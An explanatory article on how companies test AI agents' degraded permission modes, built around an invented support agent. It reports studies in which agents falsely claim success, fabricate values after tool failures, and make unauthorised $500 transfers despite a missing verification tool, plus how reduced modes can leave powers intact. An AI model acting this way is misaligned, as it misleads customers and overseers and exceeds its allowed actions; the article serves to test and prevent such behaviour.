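In the invented example used so far, reviewers catch 60% of errors, a wrong refund costs $80 and a review costs $1. Review therefore saves more than it costs when more than about 2.1% of drafts are wrong. The example agent gets 12 drafts in 100 wrong, so it should stay in draft-only mode. If careless reviewers caught only a third of the errors, the threshold would rise to 3.8%, because their reviews would save less money. Such carelessness would be a reason to improve the review before trusting the agent with more.

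Establishing an error rate as low as 2% takes many more than 100 drafts. The formula also uses an average cost, so it is little help in judging the risk of a rare $5,000 refund. The spending limits in steps 4 and 5 protect the company against such a refund, and the operator can keep them in place after the review of smaller refunds ends.

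## Are degraded modes tested as thoroughly as full autonomy?

Nobody seems to have measured how thoroughly companies test their degraded modes. A search of research preprints from 2025 and 2026 found one study that examined agents separately in each permission mode, and several that removed a tool or made it fail. The search didn't cover industry surveys, audits or system cards (the safety reports that developers publish with their models), so it can't show that companies neglect degraded modes.

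*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that public benchmarks largely assume the agent has every tool the task requires. A company that relies on benchmark scores therefore learns little about how its agent would behave after a demotion.

### Do reduced modes remove what their names suggest?

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing et al., 2026) compares 13 configurations of three coding agents: Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenCode. It lists 599 security-relevant outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project folder or reading a credentials file. For each configuration, it determines which outcomes the agent could bring about and whether the agent needed approval. The table shows six of the 13 configurations.

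| Agent and mode | Outcomes possible, of 599 | Possible without anyone's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 599 |
| Codex, Ask for approval | 597 | 318 |
| OpenCode, Build | 537 | 537 |
| OpenCode, Plan | 537 | 537 |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 552 | 79 |
| Gemini CLI, Plan | 76 | 69 |

OpenCode's Plan mode restricts the agent's usual way of editing files but leaves other ways open, so the agent can still do everything it can do in Build mode. Gemini's Plan mode removes most of the agent's power. An operator who switched both agents to Plan mode during an incident would therefore demote only the Gemini agent.

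The study shows that an operator can't infer a mode's effect from its name. It measured what each agent could do, so it doesn't show how often an agent would do these things or whether its answers stay accurate in a reduced mode.

### How agents behave without a tool they need

In read-only mode, the hypothetical support agent would receive 400 requests an hour that it can't carry out. Cheng and colleagues created a similar situation by taking existing benchmark tasks and removing the tools that every successful run had used. This made 1,036 tasks impossible, and human checkers confirmed that over 94% of a sample of 283 couldn't be completed.

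Nine models then had to judge, before starting, whether they could do each task. Averaged across four benchmarks, they wrongly decided to go ahead with between 23.5% (GPT-5.5) and 73.9% (Qwen3.5-9B) of the impossible tasks. On retail and airline tasks, which are closest to customer support, the rates ranged from 25.2% to 99.1%. Skill at ordinary tasks was a poor predictor of how well a model recognized impossible ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed more of the original tasks than any other model but decided to go ahead with 54.6% of the impossible ones.

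An agent that goes ahead with a task it can't complete may still do no harm if, for example, it looks up the order, notices that it can't pay, and says so. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran agents in a simulated environment and judged them on what they had done and said by the end. Each task had one version that the agent should complete and another that it should decline. When the reason to decline was a missing tool, 17 models handled both versions correctly 67% of the time on average, ranging from 38.0% for GPT-4o to 96.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A missing tool was the easiest of the eight reasons to recognise. The best current agents may therefore cope well with a demotion, but results vary so much between models that a company has to test its own agent.

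Degraded modes also need a separate test of what the agent tells the customer. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) showed six models a failed tool call and a user's request. A fifth of the failures were permission denials. With no special instructions, the models falsely reported success in 22.8% of responses. In the first three models tested, the false reports came mostly when the user demanded a choice between fixed answers or asked the agent to conceal the failure, and were close to zero when the request was neutral. A company that tests its degraded mode only with neutral requests could easily miss the problem.

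Requiring each response to state the status, evidence, limitation and next action reduced false reports to 0.8%. Zhu and colleagues don't report having a second person check the ratings. Every task also involved a failure, so their results don't show whether the format would make an agent deny real successes.

The way a tool withholds data also affects how honestly an agent answers. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested mainly Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model. When a tool returned an error, the model never answered dishonestly under the study's standard instructions. When the tool reported success but had blanked out the value, 45.3% of the answers were dishonest, usually because the model presented an invented or unusable value as real. An operator who hides fields from a demoted agent should therefore make the system return an explicit error.

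Developers may not get this protection by default. Sethi and colleagues checked the standard instructions of nine agent frameworks, and none told the model what to do when a tool fails. Adding one sentence that required the model to state whether the lookup had worked cut dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.9%.

### Why rarely used modes hide faults

Software engineers have long had trouble with code that runs only after something goes wrong. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) analysed 198 randomly chosen, user-reported failures in five widely used data systems. They called 48 of these catastrophic because they affected all or most users. In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software had detected an error that need not have been fatal and then handled it wrongly. Simple tests of the error-handling code would have revealed the faults behind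 58% of the catastrophic failures. Some of that code was empty or contained only a programmer's reminder to write it.

Configuration changes contributed to 23% of the 198 failures. Most of those changes were valid and turned on features that may be rarely used, and a demotion is a change of that kind. In 77% of the failures, at least two events had to occur, and their order usually mattered. An agent that works well when it starts in read-only mode might therefore fail when an operator demotes it halfway through a refund.

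These systems weren't AI agents, and the sample contained only faults that had escaped testing. The figures show where serious failures came from, but an operator can't use them to estimate how likely an untested mode is to fail.

Amazon's engineers try to avoid fallbacks, which are different mechanisms that take over when the normal one fails. AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* describes an outage from around 2001. Amazon's website displayed shipping speeds from a cache (a temporary store of data) on each web server. If a cache failed, the server queried the main database instead. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time and the servers' queries overwhelmed the database. This took down the whole website and Amazon's warehouses worldwide, which used the same database. Without the fallback, the website would only have stopped showing shipping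 speeds.

A demotion also moves work to the staff who review drafts. They can be overwhelmed, as the database was and as Waymo's remote assistants were during the San Francisco blackout.

The article also warns that faults in a fallback can stay hidden for months or years, by which time the engineers who wrote it have forgotten how it works. If a company needs a fallback, Amazon advises using it in production as often as possible. The invented company could keep 1% of its support requests in draft-only mode at all times. That would be ten requests an hour, and reviewing the four that need it would cost about $4 in staff time. The company would soon notice if the drafts stopped saving, but it still wouldn't know how the team would handle a real demotion, which would multiply the number of drafts by 100.

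### When the fallback is the most reliable part

Some safety-critical machines have a fallback that engineers trust more than the normal system. In the Simplex architecture, a design from control engineering, a complex controller runs the machine until a monitor detects that the machine is about to leave its safe range. A simpler controller then takes over. The simpler controller performs less well, but engineers can verify it much more thoroughly because it is simple.

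A demoted agent doesn't have this advantage, because the same model still writes the answers. Removing its refund tool limits the damage it can do, but the model is as complex and unpredictable as before. Only the permissions resemble the simple controller, because an engineer can check everything a read-only database role allows but not everything a model might write.

A company could get closer to the Simplex design by replacing the model during an incident with an ordinary program that answers the most common questions with approved text and passes the rest to staff. Customers would get a more limited service, but the company could check all of the program's answers in advance.

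### How many configurations and how many runs

Suppose an operator can separately allow or withdraw four permissions: changing records, sending email, making payments and saving drafts. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 configurations. Ten permissions would give 1,024. If each of the four had a third setting that required approval, there would be 81.

With a ladder of named modes, the company has only four to test, from full autonomy down to read-only mode. Shutdown needs its own check, but it produces no answers to assess. The company may want to add one or two configurations for particular tasks, such as draft-only mode for refunds with full autonomy for everything else. It can then test every configuration it uses, as long as operators don't invent new ones during an incident.

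Each configuration needs many runs, because a model may respond differently to the same request. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

**Upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n***

The last column of the table applies the bound to the support agent's 600 answers an hour.

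| Runs with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per hour at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | About 60 |
| 300 | About 1% | About 6 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | Fewer than 1 |

A mode that gives a wrong answer every minute could still pass thirty runs without a failure. In published tests by Santos-Grueiro, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made no unauthorised changes in 36 runs after it received a notice, but the true rate could still be as high as about 8%. A single failure in 300 runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

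At 300 runs each, testing all 16 configurations would take 4,800 runs, while testing the three degraded modes would take 900. The runs also have to be as varied as real requests, because 300 near-copies of one question would mostly show how the agent handles that question.

### A test suite for a degraded mode

The test suite below is for the support agent in read-only or draft-only mode. The numerical thresholds are invented, and a company should set its own based on how much harm a failure would do.

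| What should hold | Test | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden actions fail at the receiving service | Attempt each withdrawn action directly with the agent's credentials, including from a session that began before the demotion | The service rejects every attempt and no record changes |
| Answers stay accurate | Ask the same 300 questions in full autonomy and in the degraded mode | The degraded mode gives at most three more wrong answers |
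| The agent doesn't claim actions it hasn't completed | Make 300 requests for withdrawn actions, half of them from customers who insist on a yes or no | The agent never claims an action that the business system hasn't recorded |
| Users know about the mode | Check the replies in the same 300 conversations | Every customer learns what the agent can't do and who will handle the request |
| Demotion works in mid-task | Demote the agent at each step of a refund, from the first lookup to the payment provider's reply | No payment starts after the permitted delay, and each unfinished refund appears once in the staff queue |
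| The review queue holds under load | Have staff work through a replay of the busiest hour on record, with 40 wrong drafts added | No draft waits over 15 minutes, and reviewers stop at least 24 of the wrong ones |

The last test applies only to draft-only mode.

The first test bypasses the model, so its results should hardly vary and a few attempts at each action are enough. OpenCode's Plan mode shows why the tester should start from outcomes instead of tools. For the support agent, one such outcome is money or credit leaving the company, and the tester should try every way the agent's credentials might allow that to happen.

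The accuracy test also guards against excessive caution, because an agent that refused every request would never falsely claim to have paid a refund. Liu and colleagues designed their benchmark so that such an agent would score zero. They also found that in 17.8% of the runs where agents should have declined, the agents took no forbidden action but never clearly refused or asked for clarification. The support agent would fail the fourth test if it did this, since the customer might keep waiting for a refund.

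Testers shouldn't rely on the agent's own account of whether it completed an action. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that some agents given tasks in everyday apps read records, changed nothing and then reported finishing. False claims of success made up 75.8% of the failures among agents that explicitly declared a task complete. AI models judging the agents' work often missed these failures because they took a long series of actions as a sign of success.

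*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) also supports scoring against facts. When two AI judges classified agents' behaviour after a failure, their agreement was only 0.58, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement rose to 0.91 when the judges compared the agents' answers with known correct ones.

Checking the final state of the database isn't enough either, since the retail benchmark's official scorer gave full credit for unauthorised changes. The test also has to confirm that the agent still had permission when it made each change.

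### What existing guidance asks for

AWS's guidance for companies that build agents comes closest to requiring a suite like this. *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends deliberately causing failures at least once a month. For each type of failure, a company should write down in advance which fallback should start, how much loss of function is acceptable and how long recovery should take. It should block the release of any version that fails these tests. Every quarter, the operations team should rehearse its response to failures in a realistic environment, an exercise known as a game day. The review-queue test would fit well in a game day because it needs real staff.

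AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components* recommends a set of failure tests for every agent, including tests for unavailable tools and delayed approvals, and rates the risk of not having these tests as high. In related guidance, AWS tells companies to notify users when quality is degraded.

The AWS recommendations mainly cover technical faults and disrupted business processes. They don't mention permissions an operator has deliberately withdrawn, but a company could easily add that case to the same tests. AWS sells the fault-injection and monitoring products it recommends, so it has a commercial interest in this advice.

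AWS's *Graceful degradation and configuration management* sets out five levels of maturity. At the lowest, operators activate degraded service by hand, if at all. At the fourth, software activates it automatically. At the fifth, the company refines its rules from experience and shares benchmarks of how well degradation works. None of the levels explicitly requires a company to test a degraded mode before using it. A manager who relied only on these levels could approve an agent that automatically enters an untested mode.

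AWS's position on fallbacks also seems inconsistent. AWS expects agents to switch to other tools, a degraded mode or a manual process when a tool fails, but Amazon's own engineers try to avoid fallbacks. Both sets of advice call for regularly exercising any fallback a company keeps.

The US agencies' October 2026 practices concentrate on whether controls hold. According to The Vanguard USA, operators should test their controls before deploying them and have both people and AI systems try to break them. AI systems should do this only where an action outside the test couldn't harm critical systems. The agencies also recommend independent evaluators and "canaries", which reveal when an agent has reached something it shouldn't. For the support agent, a canary could be a fictitious customer record that no genuine request would lead to. The practices don't cover whether a restricted agent still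 serves customers well, perhaps because they focus on training and evaluation.

Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells an agent to stop and checks that it has lost access and stopped all activity. The article recommends that these drills include agents working as a team. A drill for demotion would also have to check that the permitted functions still work. The support company should run it with a test copy of the billing agent switched on, to check whether that agent pays refunds the support agent can no longer issue.

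### Does a mode with fewer powers need less testing?

A company could reasonably argue that a degraded mode needs less testing than full autonomy. A read-only agent can't pay a wrong refund, so the company doesn't have to test hundreds of refund decisions. Its answers come from a model that the company has already tested in full autonomy. The mode may also run for only a few hours a year, which limits the total harm.

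This argument assumes that the agent has lost those powers, which the company can confirm only by testing. Tests run in full autonomy also leave out much of what the agent does after a demotion, because it could carry out most requests during those tests. If a read-only agent falsely claimed to have completed 1% of the 400 requests an hour that it can't carry out, it would mislead four customers an hour.

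Removing a tool can make the remaining ones more dangerous. In tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a verification tool was missing and then made unauthorised $500 transfers anyway. Similarly, if an operator withdrew the support agent's paid address check but left it able to change delivery addresses, the agent could change them without checking. An operator who removes a safeguard should also remove the actions that depend on it.

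A degraded mode can still have a smaller test suite than full autonomy. The suite above needs about 600 conversations per mode, plus the direct attempts at forbidden actions, and software can run most of it after each update. The rehearsal with staff is harder to arrange, but an hour with 14 reviewers would cost only about $420 in wages.
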